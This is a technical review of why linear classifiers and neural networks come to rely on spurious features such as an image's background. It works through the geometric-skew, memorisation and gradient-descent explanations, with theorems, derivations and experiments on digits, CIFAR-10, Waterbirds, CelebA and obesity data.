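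How much discarding data helps is less certain than whether it helps. In the theorem for two Gaussian classes of unequal size, the guaranteed ratio of the error with all the data to the error after discarding some grows only as the twelfth root of the imbalance, so a thousandfold imbalance contributes a factor of less than 2.

### Digits and photographs with random features

The digit task described at the start is the most direct test of the theorem, because it uses a linear max-margin classifier and meets all five conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues turned each image into 50,000 random features by multiplying its 784 pixels by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers and setting negative results to zero (ReLU). The spurious feature they added was +100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector. They trained on up to 6,400 images.

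The norm needed to separate the digits by core features alone rose with the number of images, as the explanation for the falling test accuracy requires. They found both the rising norm and the falling accuracy again on CIFAR-10 photographs, this time using only the first two of the ten classes. (Random features classify a grouping of five classes against five poorly even when nothing shifts, so a drop in accuracy there would have meant little.)

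These runs support the premise and the prediction, but they don't show that rare, hard images cause the growth. With 50,000 features and at most 6,400 points, the norm could grow even if every image were equally hard. If n training points have equal length L and are all at right angles to one another, the smallest weights that give each a margin of 1 have a norm of √n/L, because each point adds 1/L² to the squared norm. The norm then grows with n although no point is harder than any other. In this example, κ is 0.1 if 1% of the points are exceptions.

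A result in *Malign Overfitting* (2022) contains the same square root. In a high-dimensional Gaussian model with n training points, a classifier that uses only core features and has weights of length 1 achieves a margin of 1/(4√n) with high probability. Scaling that margin up to 1 takes a norm of 4√n. This is only an upper bound on the norm needed, so it does not prove that the norm has to grow with n.

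### Obesity and public transport

An experiment on tabular data avoids the problem of excess features. Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset that records people's height, weight, gender, habits and level of obesity. They dropped the middle level, then grouped the three levels below it into one class and the three above it into another. This left 1,892 people, 729 of whom they set aside for testing. They scaled the 20 features to lie between −1 and 1 and fitted a linear classifier directly to them, so there were far fewer weights than training points.

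One feature recorded whether a person mainly used public transport. In the original data it agreed with the label 47% of the time, so the two were nearly uncorrelated. The max-margin classifier gave the feature a relative weight, w_sp/‖w‖, of 0.008 and labelled the whole test set correctly.

They then drew a biased training set of 581 people for whom the transport feature agreed with the label and 10 for whom it disagreed. The relative weight rose to 0.12, about 15 times its earlier value. Accuracy was 99.5% on test points where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed, not much better than guessing between two classes.

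The transport feature is always at one end of its range or the other, so switching it moves a person by 0.24 relative to the boundary, even though its relative weight of 0.12 contributes only about 1.4% of the squared norm. The drop in accuracy suggests that many people lie within that distance of the boundary, unlike most of the animals in the uniform example.

The norm needed to fit the data without the transport feature again grew with the number of people. With 20 features, the model has little room to give each person a separate share of the weight, so this result is better evidence for the conjecture about rare, hard points than the random-feature runs are. However, the biased training set has 591 people and the original has 1,163, so the size of the set changed along with the correlation. The smaller sample might cause some errors, but it wouldn't explain why the errors are so concentrated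 among people whose transport feature disagrees with the label.

### Coloured lines and a deep network

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for the effect in a 20-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They drew a vertical line down the middle of each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line across the first channel. Each line could take one of two brightness values, and they assigned one of the 16 possible combinations to each class. During training, half the images in a class carried that class's own combination and the other half carried one belonging to another class. The network lost 10 percentage points of accuracy or more when the correlation changed at test time.

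The geometric skew explanation is less exact for deep networks because margin has no settled definition for them. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore replaced the norm with the distance the weights move from their starting values by the time the network fits its training data. For a fully connected network on the digits, this distance grew with the number of images. For the ResNet, it levelled off with Adam and a decaying step size but kept growing with plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed step size. However, some of the stochastic gradient descent runs stopped at 99% training accuracy instead of 100%.

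Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the decaying step size, which is plausible because smaller steps change the weights less. But then the measure depends on the training schedule as well as the data. The loss of accuracy also need not come from geometry alone. A class's own lines appear on half its images, about nine times as often as any other combination, and that imbalance can by itself bias gradient descent. The ResNet fails in the way the theory suggests it would, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

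### Pretrained features

Chaudhuri and colleagues come closer to testing the geometric account on features people use in practice. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained it further on two standard benchmarks. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of water birds and land birds, most of them on the matching background. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, including far more blond women than blond men, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond.

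They then froze the network and retrained only its last layer, which is a linear classifier, on a subset with groups of equal size. To see whether the benefit depended on having many features, they repeated the comparison with four features, the directions that account for about 99% of the variance. The table gives test accuracy, overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Features | Worst group, all data | Worst group, equal groups | Average, all data | Average, equal groups |
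|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 63% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 66% | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 36% | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| CelebA | 4 | 40% | 83% | 95% | 90% |

Discarding data helped the worst group about as much with four features as with 2,048. A linear classifier with four weights cannot memorise thousands of images, so memorisation in the last layer is not needed to explain the gain. But the network that produced the features was trained on the unbalanced images and may have already memorised some of them.

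There is little evidence that the features have long tails. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted the distribution of the leading features in each group and called them long-tailed "in the sense that they do not look like the uniform distribution", but a non-uniform distribution can still be bounded. They did not measure how the norm changes with group size. Equalising the group sizes also removes both the statistical and the geometric skew, so we can't separate their effects using the accuracy figures.

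A cleaner test would need a natural dataset in which researchers can remove the spurious feature and measure the norm that the remaining features require. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the field lacked such datasets when they wrote. The spurious feature in the digit datasets is easy to remove but artificial, while in realistic datasets it is often unclear what the spurious feature is. Group labels only partly help. Nguyen and colleagues found that the labels in standard benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) tried to build a dataset free of every spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse on unfamiliar distributions than on the training distribution, so some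 of the gap that people attribute to these skews may have another cause.

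## Noise dimensions: fitting the exceptions by memorising them

Geometric skew makes the exceptions easy to fit because shape separates them more easily than it separates the majority. But exceptions can be easy to fit even when every animal is equally easy to recognise. A photograph contains hundreds of details unrelated to the label, such as the outline of a cloud or the pattern of stones on the ground. If only ten animals stand on the wrong background, a classifier can learn to recognise those ten photographs by their irrelevant details and use the background to classify the rest.

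Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this with a model that adds random coordinates to the four-point dataset. An input has d coordinates:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core coordinate is y itself, so shape is a perfect feature and equally strong in every animal. The background sign z equals y with probability 0.9 in training but only 0.1 at test time, and equals −y otherwise. The last part, δ, is d − 2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

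Without δ, one exception of each kind is enough to reduce the background's weight to zero. Adding the noise coordinates can reverse that result, even though they contain no information about a new photograph's label.

### What it costs to memorise a few points

Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product of a noise vector with itself is about d, the number of coordinates. The dot product of two different noise vectors is zero on average, with a typical size of √d. For d = 300, the first is about 300 and the second is typically about 17 in size.

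Let k be the number of minority points, and build the noise weights out of their noise vectors:

w_noise = c · Σ yⱼδⱼ, summed over the minority points

On a minority point, these weights add about c·d to the margin, because the point's own noise vector is part of the sum. The other vectors contribute a random amount of about c·√(kd). Majority points and new photographs get only this random amount. With k = 10 and d = 300, each minority point gains about 300c, while every other point moves up or down by about 55c.

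Raising the minority margins by an amount a requires c = a/d. The squared norm of the noise weights is then about a²k/d, so memorising needs a larger norm as the number of exceptions k grows and a smaller one as the number of noise dimensions d grows.

The classifier in this model has no intercept, so the letter b can stand for B·w_sp, the margin that the background adds or removes. To give the majority a margin of 1, the core weight must be 1 − b. On the minority, the two features then supply only (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b, and the noise weights have to add the missing 2b. The total cost is

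‖w‖² ≈ (1 − b)² + b²/B² + 4b²k/d

The three terms are the cost of using shape, using the background and memorising the exceptions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest mixture:

b = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/d)

For k = 10, d = 300 and B = 10, b is about 0.87 and the core weight is about 0.13. The squared norm is also about 0.13, roughly four fifths of it from memorisation, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses shape alone. All ten exceptions in the training set have a margin of about 1. A new cow on sand has an average margin of 1 − 2b = −0.75, because its noise vector was not in the training set, and the classifier will almost certainly label it "camel".

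This rough estimate ignores the noise added to the majority margins. The last column of the table gives the typical size of that noise for d = 300 and B = 10.

| Exceptions k | b = B·w_sp | w_core | Disturbance of a majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

With ten exceptions among a thousand points, the worst-affected majority points would lose about three times 0.32, which is nearly all of their margin. To restore that margin, the true max-margin classifier needs larger weights than the estimate predicts. The estimate is most reliable when k is a small fraction of d.

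The formula also depends on the scale of the background. If B = 1, b stays below 1/2 however many dimensions there are, so the shape always gets more weight than the background. Even when small weights are enough to memorise the exceptions, the classifier relies more on the background than on the shape only if the background needs a smaller weight to achieve the same margin.

### The theorem and its proof

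Puli and colleagues turn the trade-off into a theorem about the max-margin classifier on n training points. There are positive constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the conditions

- 0 < k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n)
- B > C₂ · √(d/k)

imply that B·w_sp > w_core with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) over the draw of the training set. On a new minority point, the margin is then a normal variable centred on the negative number w_core − B·w_sp. Accuracy on such points is at most 50%, no better than a coin toss.

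The proof compares the cheapest classifier that satisfies B·w_sp > w_core with the cheapest one that does not. An upper bound on the first comes from an example. Give the core feature no weight, give the background just enough for the majority, and memorise the exceptions. The squared norm is about

4k/d + 1/B²

plus a correction for the disturbance. The second condition of the theorem keeps that correction small.

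For the other kind of classifier, Puli and colleagues derive a lower bound through the dual of the max-margin problem, which here amounts to averaging constraints. Take all k minority points and 9k majority points. If w_core is at least B·w_sp, the two features together add at most 2·w_core to the average margin of this set. The noise weights have to supply the rest of the required 1, but they can only act through the average of 10k independent noise vectors, whose length is about √(d/10k). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

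‖w‖² ≥ 1 / (4 + d/(10k)), approximately

When d is much larger than k, this is close to 10k/d. Memorising the exceptions adds only 4k/d to the squared norm, so the classifier that uses the background has the smaller norm as long as 1/B² is less than the difference. That is why the required B grows with d/k. In very high dimensions, even a classifier that relies mainly on shape can reduce its norm by memorising points, so the background must add little enough norm to keep the total smaller. The condition k < n/10 comes from averaging over 10k points.

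### More training points than weights

Puli and colleagues show in a corollary that the effect doesn't require overparameterization, which many people use to explain spurious correlations because a model with more weights than training points has room to memorise. If d = τn for some τ between 0 and 1, the background still outweighs the shape when k is below both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log 3n), with B large enough as before.

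As proved, the corollary applies only to enormous datasets, because the constants in the appendix make C₁ more than five million. For the corollary to cover a single exception, a training set of 1,000 points would need over 40 million dimensions, and a dataset with fewer dimensions than points would need more than 100 million points.

The same argument still gives useful numbers at ordinary sizes. The lower bound also holds when averaging over all n points instead of 10k, where it becomes about 1/(4 + d/n), which is above 1/5 whenever d is less than n. With 10,000 training points, 5,000 dimensions, five exceptions and B = 10, a classifier that relies at least as much on shape as on the background has a squared norm of at least about 0.22. A classifier that uses the background and memorises the five exceptions has a squared norm of about 0.014, which remains far below 0.22 after allowing for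 the disturbance of the majority margins. The max-margin classifier therefore relies more on the background than on shape, even though it has only half as many weights as training points.

One can also describe this as a geometric skew by counting the noise coordinates among the core ones. The bounds of Nagarajan and colleagues still hold, because the noise has the same distribution in training and at test time. On the core coordinate alone, κ is exactly 1, as in the four-point dataset. Separating k points with shape and noise together takes a squared norm of about k/(k + d) when k is small. For ten exceptions in 300 dimensions this is 0.03, while a full set of 1,000 points needs at least 0.77, so κ is about 0.2.

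Those bounds don't guarantee errors. Puli and colleagues give an example of a linear classifier, trained on 1,000 points with d = 200, that labelled every test point correctly despite a nonzero weight on the background. In their theorem, whether the classifier does worse than chance on new exceptions depends on how the background's contribution compares with the shape's.

### The experiment with 300 dimensions

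With d = 300, B = 10 and 1,000 training points, the linear model classified every training point correctly, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data with the correlation reversed, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It was right on about 90% of the test points whose background agreed with the label and about 30% of those whose background disagreed. Its loss on the minority training points had fallen close to zero, so it fitted the exceptions in training but failed on most new ones, as one would expect from memorisation.

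It is less clear that the max-margin classifier explains the result. About 100 of the 1,000 points are exceptions, so k·log(3n) is about 800, which exceeds d even if C₁ were 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply. The estimate is also outside its range, but it gives b = 0.43 and a core weight of 0.57, which would put new minority points on the correct side on average. Correcting for the neglected disturbance would increase the weight norm needed for memorisation.

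Puli and colleagues conclude that training did not get stuck, because the final training loss was around 10⁻⁹. But scaling up any separating classifier also lowers the loss, so the model may still have been far from the max-margin direction.

Memorising is a form of overfitting, which is usually treated by penalising the norm of the weights. In a run with d = 800, a penalty with a coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones made the model do worse than no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that the background and the noise reduce the loss more than the shape does when the norm is tightly limited.

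Holstege and colleagues found a similar pattern with a slightly noisy core feature. They used 1,000 training points with 10% exceptions and B = 5, and split noise of a fixed total size among more and more coordinates. As the number of coordinates grew, logistic regression increasingly used the noise to fit the exceptions and the spurious feature to fit the other points.

### When the core feature is noisy as well

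In the model that Sagawa and colleagues had analysed three years earlier, every classifier must memorise. The core feature, shape, is the label plus Gaussian noise with a variance of at least 1, so it points to the wrong class for at least 16% of animals. The background has the same scale as the shape (B = 1) but hardly any noise. The model also has N noise features, scaled so that the squared length of a point's noise vector stays near a constant s² however large N is.

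A classifier that ignores the background has to memorise the points whose shape is misleading or too weak, which make up a fixed share of all n points. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its squared norm is at least a constant times n/s². A classifier that ignores the shape has to memorise only the minority points, and they construct one whose squared norm is at most a constant plus another constant times k/s². If minority points are rare enough, the second classifier has the smaller norm. Sagawa and colleagues then extend the argument to classifiers that mix the two features.

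Their theorem covers training sets with at least 100 minority points and at least 2,000 majority points per minority point, so at least 200,000 points in all. It also requires a background noise variance of at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority points, and s² of at most n_maj/360,000. Once N is large enough, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group, with high probability. With no noise features, the error on the worst group can be below one quarter. This second result assumes unlimited data, a core variance of 1, a noiseless background and a loss that gives the four groups equal total weight.

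Reweighting changes how much each point counts towards the loss but leaves the constraints of the max-margin problem unchanged. It therefore helps a small model that can't fit every training point but has no effect, in the limit, on a large one that can. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which analyses training without reweighting, notes that Sagawa and colleagues found the harm from overparameterization when using the reweighted loss. Without reweighting, their models did badly on the worst group at every size.

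Simulations with 3,000 points and 10% exceptions followed the same pattern. A model too small to fit its training data had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, or made the groups equal in size, larger models no longer did worse. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier on 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while classifiers with enough features to fit the training set had at least 42.4%.

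This theory requires noise in the core feature. If the shape predicted the label perfectly, a classifier could use it without memorising any examples, and with B = 1 it would need no larger a weight than the background. Puli and colleagues assume a perfect shape and get the same preference for the background from a large B. They regard Sagawa and colleagues' model as an instance of the older explanation based on a noisy core feature, which they say can't account for results like theirs.

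### Beyond the max-margin classifier

*Malign Overfitting* goes further and shows that, in some high-dimensional problems, every method that separates the training data with a positive margin will fail. The training data come from two environments, for example two hospitals, and the method knows which point came from which. In environment e, points with label y are centred at

y · (μ_core + θₑ · μ_sp)

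with Gaussian noise in all d directions. The vectors μ_core and μ_sp point in random directions at right angles to each other. The number θₑ sets the strength of the spurious correlation. It is 1 in the first environment and may be 0 in the second, while at test time it can be anything from −1 to 1. The robust error is the error at the worst such value.

For any target error and any positive margin, however small, there are signal strengths and a dimension d larger than the number of training points N for which two statements hold, each with probability at least 99%. First, a two-stage procedure that doesn't have to fit every training point achieves a robust error below the target. Second, any rule whose classifier separates the training set by more than the chosen margin has a robust error of at least 1/2. The signal strengths and dimension depend on the chosen margin, and each environment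 must have more than 65 training points.

Near-orthogonality is again the reason. A rule knows nothing about the two signal directions except what the training points reveal, so any part of the weight vector that isn't a combination of those points has almost no effect on new predictions. What remains has the form

w = Σ βᵢ · yᵢ · xᵢ

Because the points are nearly at right angles, the margin of point i depends mostly on its own coefficient βᵢ. Fitting all the points in the first environment therefore requires the sum of their coefficients to be positive and not too small. Each of those points contains μ_sp as well as μ_core, so w contains both. If the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the core signal, w is at least as aligned with μ_sp as with μ_core. The average margin at θ = −1 is then zero or negative, and the error is at least 1/2.

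If θ₂ were strongly negative, fitting the points from the second environment would pull w the other way and could cancel the spurious part. The theorem excludes this by requiring θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288·N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two environments and γ is the chosen margin, measured relative to the length of the noise vectors.

Simulations with 800 points in one environment and 100 in the other agree with the theorem. Five training methods designed to suppress spurious features did better than ordinary training in low dimensions. As the dimension d grew, all five began to fit the training set perfectly, and their advantage shrank.

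Puli and colleagues correctly put this model in the same category as the one from Sagawa and colleagues, because its core feature is noisy and the spurious feature adds information. But noise in the core feature is a smaller part of the explanation here. When the target error is below 1/(100N), μ_core itself separates the whole training set with probability above 99%. So a good separating classifier exists, but no rule can reliably distinguish it from the many bad ones with similar margins.

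The core feature is easier to find in Puli and colleagues' model. When there are more training points than dimensions, only the linear classifier that uses shape, the core feature, alone gives every training point the same positive margin. This is not the max-margin classifier because its norm is larger.

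## How gradient descent keeps a spurious weight for a very long time

Geometric skew and memorisation both lead the max-margin classifier to use the background, because doing so lets it reach the required margin with a smaller weight norm. In the four-point dataset, using the background does not reduce the norm, and a single point whose background disagrees with its label is enough to bring the max-margin classifier's w_sp to zero. Gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction, but it can still keep a spurious weight on this dataset for a very long time.

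Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 points from this dataset, with B = 1 and the logistic loss. Even after long training, the background's share of the weight norm seemed to have settled well above zero, at a level that rose with p. They attribute this to statistical skew, which means that the majority group has more points than the minority group. The imbalance changes the path gradient descent takes towards the max-margin classifier, but not the max-margin classifier itself.

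### The first step

Suppose training starts with all weights at zero. Every margin is then zero, so under the exponential loss every point pulls equally hard on the weights, and the first update is the step size times the plain average of y·x over the training set. In the core coordinate, each point contributes 1. In the background coordinate, majority points contribute +B and minority points −B, which averages to

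p·B − (1 − p)·B = (2p − 1)·B

When 90% of the points are in the majority group (p = 0.9) and B = 1, the first gradient step moves w_sp 0.8 times as far as w_core. At p = 0.5, the two groups' contributions to the gradient for w_sp cancel, so w_sp does not change.

Unlike the max-margin problem, the update in this step involves an average. That average is nonzero for any feature that correlates with the label, even though shape alone would be enough to predict it.

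After the first step, the exceptions have smaller margins than the other points, so each contributes more to the gradient. But every point's contribution shrinks as the classifier improves. In this dataset, w_core grows at a rate equal to the average exponential loss. When the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.0001, w_core grows ten thousand times more slowly than at the start, and when B = 1, w_sp can't change any faster than w_core.

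### The exact weights

For B = 1 and the exponential loss, one can solve for the weights at every moment of training. It helps to replace the separate steps by a continuous motion, the limit of very small steps, in which the time t equals the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Majority points have the margin w_core + w_sp and minority points w_core − w_sp, so the loss is

p·e^(−(w_core + w_sp)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(w_core − w_sp))

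Each weight moves at a speed equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight. Adding and subtracting the two speeds separates the groups:

- the majority margin grows at the speed 2p·e^(−(majority margin))
- the minority margin grows at the speed 2(1 − p)·e^(−(minority margin))

Neither equation involves the other group. A quantity m that starts at zero and grows at the speed a·e^(−m) is equal to ln(1 + at), so

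w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_core − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Half the sum of these is w_core, and half the difference is w_sp. The table gives the values for p = 0.9.

| t | Loss | w_core | w_sp | w_sp / w_core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.457 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.261 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.126 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 17.91 | 1.10 | 0.061 |
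| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.33 | 1.10 | 0.030 |

Squaring the time roughly halves the ratio. For large t,

w_sp / w_core ≈ ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 ln t)

and ln t doubles when t is squared. The ratio reaches 0.1 at t ≈ 100,000. Getting it down to 0.01 takes until t ≈ 10⁴⁸.

### The spurious weight never comes back down

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the first step as a misstep that later gradients take exponentially long to undo. In the exact solution, they never undo it. The spurious weight rises throughout training and levels off at

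½ ln(p/(1 − p))

which is about 1.10 for p = 0.9. Only the ratio falls, because w_core keeps growing.

The weight stops at this value because the two groups then pull on it equally hard in opposite directions. With nine majority points to each exception, this happens when each exception pulls nine times as hard as a majority point. A point's pull falls exponentially with its margin, so the exceptions' margin has to be smaller by ln 9, or about 2.20. This gap equals 2·w_sp, so w_sp is about 1.10. If w_sp fell below that, the majority's pull would outweigh the exceptions' and raise it again.

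The same number follows from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about the remainder ρ(t) in their formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t). For almost every dataset whose support vectors span the data, ρ(t) settles on a fixed vector, at which each support vector's pull is in proportion to its coefficient in the max-margin solution. Here that solution is

(1, 0) = ½·(1, 1) + ½·(1, −1)

so each group has a total coefficient of one half. In a training set of 1,000 points, 900 majority points share one half and 100 exceptions share the other, and each exception must again pull nine times as hard. The group sizes have no effect on ŵ, but they do affect the remainder. Since the main term grows only like log t, a fixed remainder stays visible for a very long time.

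The limit of w_sp depends on the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so reducing the exceptions from 10% to 0.1% raises it only from 1.10 to 3.45. Having fewer exceptions also slows the growth of w_core, and at t = 10⁴ the ratio w_sp/w_core is 0.53 for p = 0.999, compared with 0.126 for p = 0.9.

Only the proportion p matters, so gradient descent follows exactly the same path on a larger training set with the same p. A geometric skew may disappear with more data, as it did in the simulation from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The same paper notes that even with that much data, a linear classifier trained for a finite number of epochs (passes through the training set) still depends on the spurious feature.

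Small neural networks also keep spurious features. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on strings of ±1 values in which a complicated rule (the core feature) always gives the label and a simpler rule (the spurious feature) usually does. The networks eventually learned the complicated rule, even when the simpler one matched the label 99% of the time, but they also kept the simpler rule, and its last-layer weights stayed stable. A stronger correlation between the simpler rule and the label delayed learning of the core feature, as it does in the linear model, though in the networks the delay was slight up to a threshold and then rose sharply.

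LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a worse outcome for two-layer networks. Their label depends on whether two coordinates are equal, which no single linear boundary can determine, and a third coordinate agrees with the label on a majority of points. The network learns the third coordinate first. The majority points then have such large margins that learning slows down while the core feature is still suppressed. If the minority's share shrinks fast enough as the number of input coordinates grows, accuracy on the minority tends to zero over the training period they analyse. For a fixed share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the spurious one. In both papers the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one, so simplicity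 bias also contributes. The four-point dataset shows that a spurious weight can persist without simplicity bias.

### How long this is in practice

The loss can become very small while the weights still point in the wrong direction. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls at least as fast as a constant over t, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit only like 1/log t. They conclude that getting close to the max-margin classifier may require training until the loss is exponentially small. In the four-point dataset with p = 0.9, the ratio is still about 0.054 when the loss reaches 10⁻⁹, so the classifier still uses the background if training stops when the loss looks negligible.

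Smaller steps make the wait longer, because t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. In their run on 2,048 points, Nagarajan and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and batches of 32, so one epoch takes 64 steps and advances t by 0.064. Reaching t = 100 would take about 1,560 epochs, and t = 10⁴ about 156,000, so it makes sense that the curves looked flat.

The logarithmic rate applies to plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (Axiotis and Sviridenko, 2023) cites a result that increasing the step size during training improves the rate to the order of log t/√t for the exponential loss. Weight decay, a penalty on the norm of the weights, also speeds up convergence. Oversampling the exceptions until the groups are equal in size removes the initial push toward the spurious feature.

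### The logistic loss

Under the logistic loss, a point with margin m pulls with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m). The two groups separate in the same way, and their margins satisfy

m + e^m = 1 + 2pt for the majority

m + e^m = 1 + 2(1 − p)t for the minority

These equations have no solution in elementary functions, but they are easy to solve numerically. For p = 0.9, w_sp is 1.137 at t = 100 and then falls towards its limit of 1.10. So the weight does shrink under this loss, but only by a few hundredths. The ratio is 0.28 at t = 100 and 0.126 at t = 10⁴, almost the same as under the exponential loss.

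The appendix by Nagarajan and colleagues gives an upper bound on the ratio for the logistic loss that cannot be right, because it is negative whenever p exceeds 0.5. The numerator contains ln((1 − p)/p) where one would expect ln(p/(1 − p)). Inverting the fraction doesn't repair the proof, because the proof would then require w_sp to stay below ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) at all times, and w_sp does not. The limiting behaviour they describe still holds, because for large t, m is negligible next to e^m and the equations reduce to those for the exponential loss.

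### The general theorem

The four-point dataset has only one core value per class. Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to core features with many coordinates and any mixture of easy and hard animals, provided that the core features have the same distribution in the training set's majority and minority groups. Every majority animal then has a counterpart of the same shape on the other background. This rules out a geometric skew, and the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight.

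They also assume the exponential loss, continuous time, zero initial weights and no intercept. Their theorem concerns the ratio

B·w_sp / |w_core · x_core|

for a training point, which compares how much the background and the shape contribute to the output. Up to constant factors, and for large t, the ratio is at most

ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(t + 1)

and at least

ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M·ln(t + 1))

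where M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training point and c = 2(2M − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p.

The proof follows the background's contribution B·w_sp. Because the groups have identical core features, the shape affects both of them through the same factor, and the speed of B·w_sp is a product:

B² · A(t) · [p·e^(−B·w_sp) − (1 − p)·e^(B·w_sp)]

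Here A(t) is the average of e^(−s), where s is the shape's part of the margin. The bracket is positive while the background's contribution, B·w_sp, is below ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), and zero at that value. The contribution starts at zero, so it rises towards that value and never passes it. The shape's part of the margin grows in proportion to ln t, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Dividing the background's contribution by the shape's part gives the upper bound.

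The lower bound requires showing that A(t) does not shrink so quickly that B·w_sp stalls near zero. Nagarajan and colleagues bound A(t) from below by (t + 1)^(−2M) and sum the resulting growth from time zero. That bound on A(t) holds only late in training, so summing from time zero isn't valid. But w_sp never decreases, so one can start the sum at a later time, which gives a smaller constant.

The resulting bound is loose. For the four-point dataset with B = 1 and p = 0.9, the printed proof would put B·w_sp at 0.23 or more, when it actually approaches 1.10. A different estimate of A(t) gives the exact limit:

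1. If R is the length of the longest input vector, the slope of the loss is at most R times the loss. The loss therefore can't fall faster than 1/(1 + R²t).
2. While B·w_sp is between zero and its ceiling, A(t) is at least as large as the loss.
3. The sum of 1/(1 + R²t) over all time is infinite. If B·w_sp stopped short of the ceiling, the bracket would stay above some positive number and B·w_sp would grow without limit, which contradicts the ceiling.

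The background's contribution therefore always approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) under the theorem's assumptions, whatever the shapes of the animals and whatever the value of B. For a training point to which the max-margin classifier gives a margin of m, the ratio is approximately

ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2m·ln t)

for large t. The hardest animals have m = 1, and the background counts for most in their case.

### Relying on the background without making mistakes

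With B = 1, the minority margin ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) is positive as soon as training starts, so the classifier labels all four points correctly throughout training, even while w_sp is 70% of w_core. Changing a majority animal's background doesn't cause an error either, because the result is one of the two minority points, which are also in the training set. The same reasoning applies to the general theorem. Every majority animal has a counterpart in the minority, so a classifier that fits its training set also labels every training animal correctly after a change of background.

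With a stronger background, errors occur early in training. At the start, the minority margin changes at the rate 1 − B²(2p − 1), which is negative for p = 0.9 once B exceeds about 1.12. The first steps then misclassify the minority points, and training has to correct them later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly concludes, for a linearised model of neural networks, that when the spurious feature is common and stronger than the core feature, the network learns it faster at first and the expected margin of a minority point is negative.

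Later in training, the classifier makes an error only when an input has something that the training set didn't contain, such as a larger spurious feature, which the fourth condition for an easy task permits at test time. The classifier mislabels an animal on the wrong background once the background's magnitude exceeds w_core/w_sp. Longer training makes the classifier safer by raising this threshold, but very gradually. For p = 0.9 and a training magnitude of 1, the threshold is 3.8 at t = 100, 7.9 at t = 10⁴ and 16 at t = 10⁸.

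The other possibility is an animal whose shape is less clear than any in the training set. At t = 10⁴, a cow with a core value of 0.1 gets a margin of 0.87 from its shape. Grass adds 1.10 and sand subtracts 1.10, so the classifier labels the cow correctly on grass but labels it a camel on sand. A classifier that had converged to the max-margin direction would label it correctly on both backgrounds.

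### Duplicating points without changing the geometry

A real dataset with few exceptions to the spurious correlation usually has both skews, so a failure on it could come from either. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by duplicating majority points, which increases p but leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged because the copies add no new constraints. If a model relies more on the spurious feature after training on the enlarged set, geometric skew did not cause the increase.

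One experiment used a linear classifier on the obesity data, again with public transport as the spurious feature. Two training sets of 500 points each had equal numbers of distinct people in the majority and minority groups. Repeated majority points brought the majority to 75% of one set and 85% of the other. Training ran for 10,000 epochs, far more than the classifier needed to fit every point. The relative weight w_sp/‖w‖ fell very slowly towards its final value near zero, and more slowly in the 85% set.

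That order agrees with the theory, in which the limit of the background's contribution is 0.55 for a 75% majority and 0.87 for an 85% majority. With a step size of 0.01 and batches of 32, the 10,000 epochs amount to only t ≈ 1,600. The experiment does not match the theorem exactly, because the two groups contain equal numbers of distinct people but their core features are not identical, so a small geometric skew may remain.

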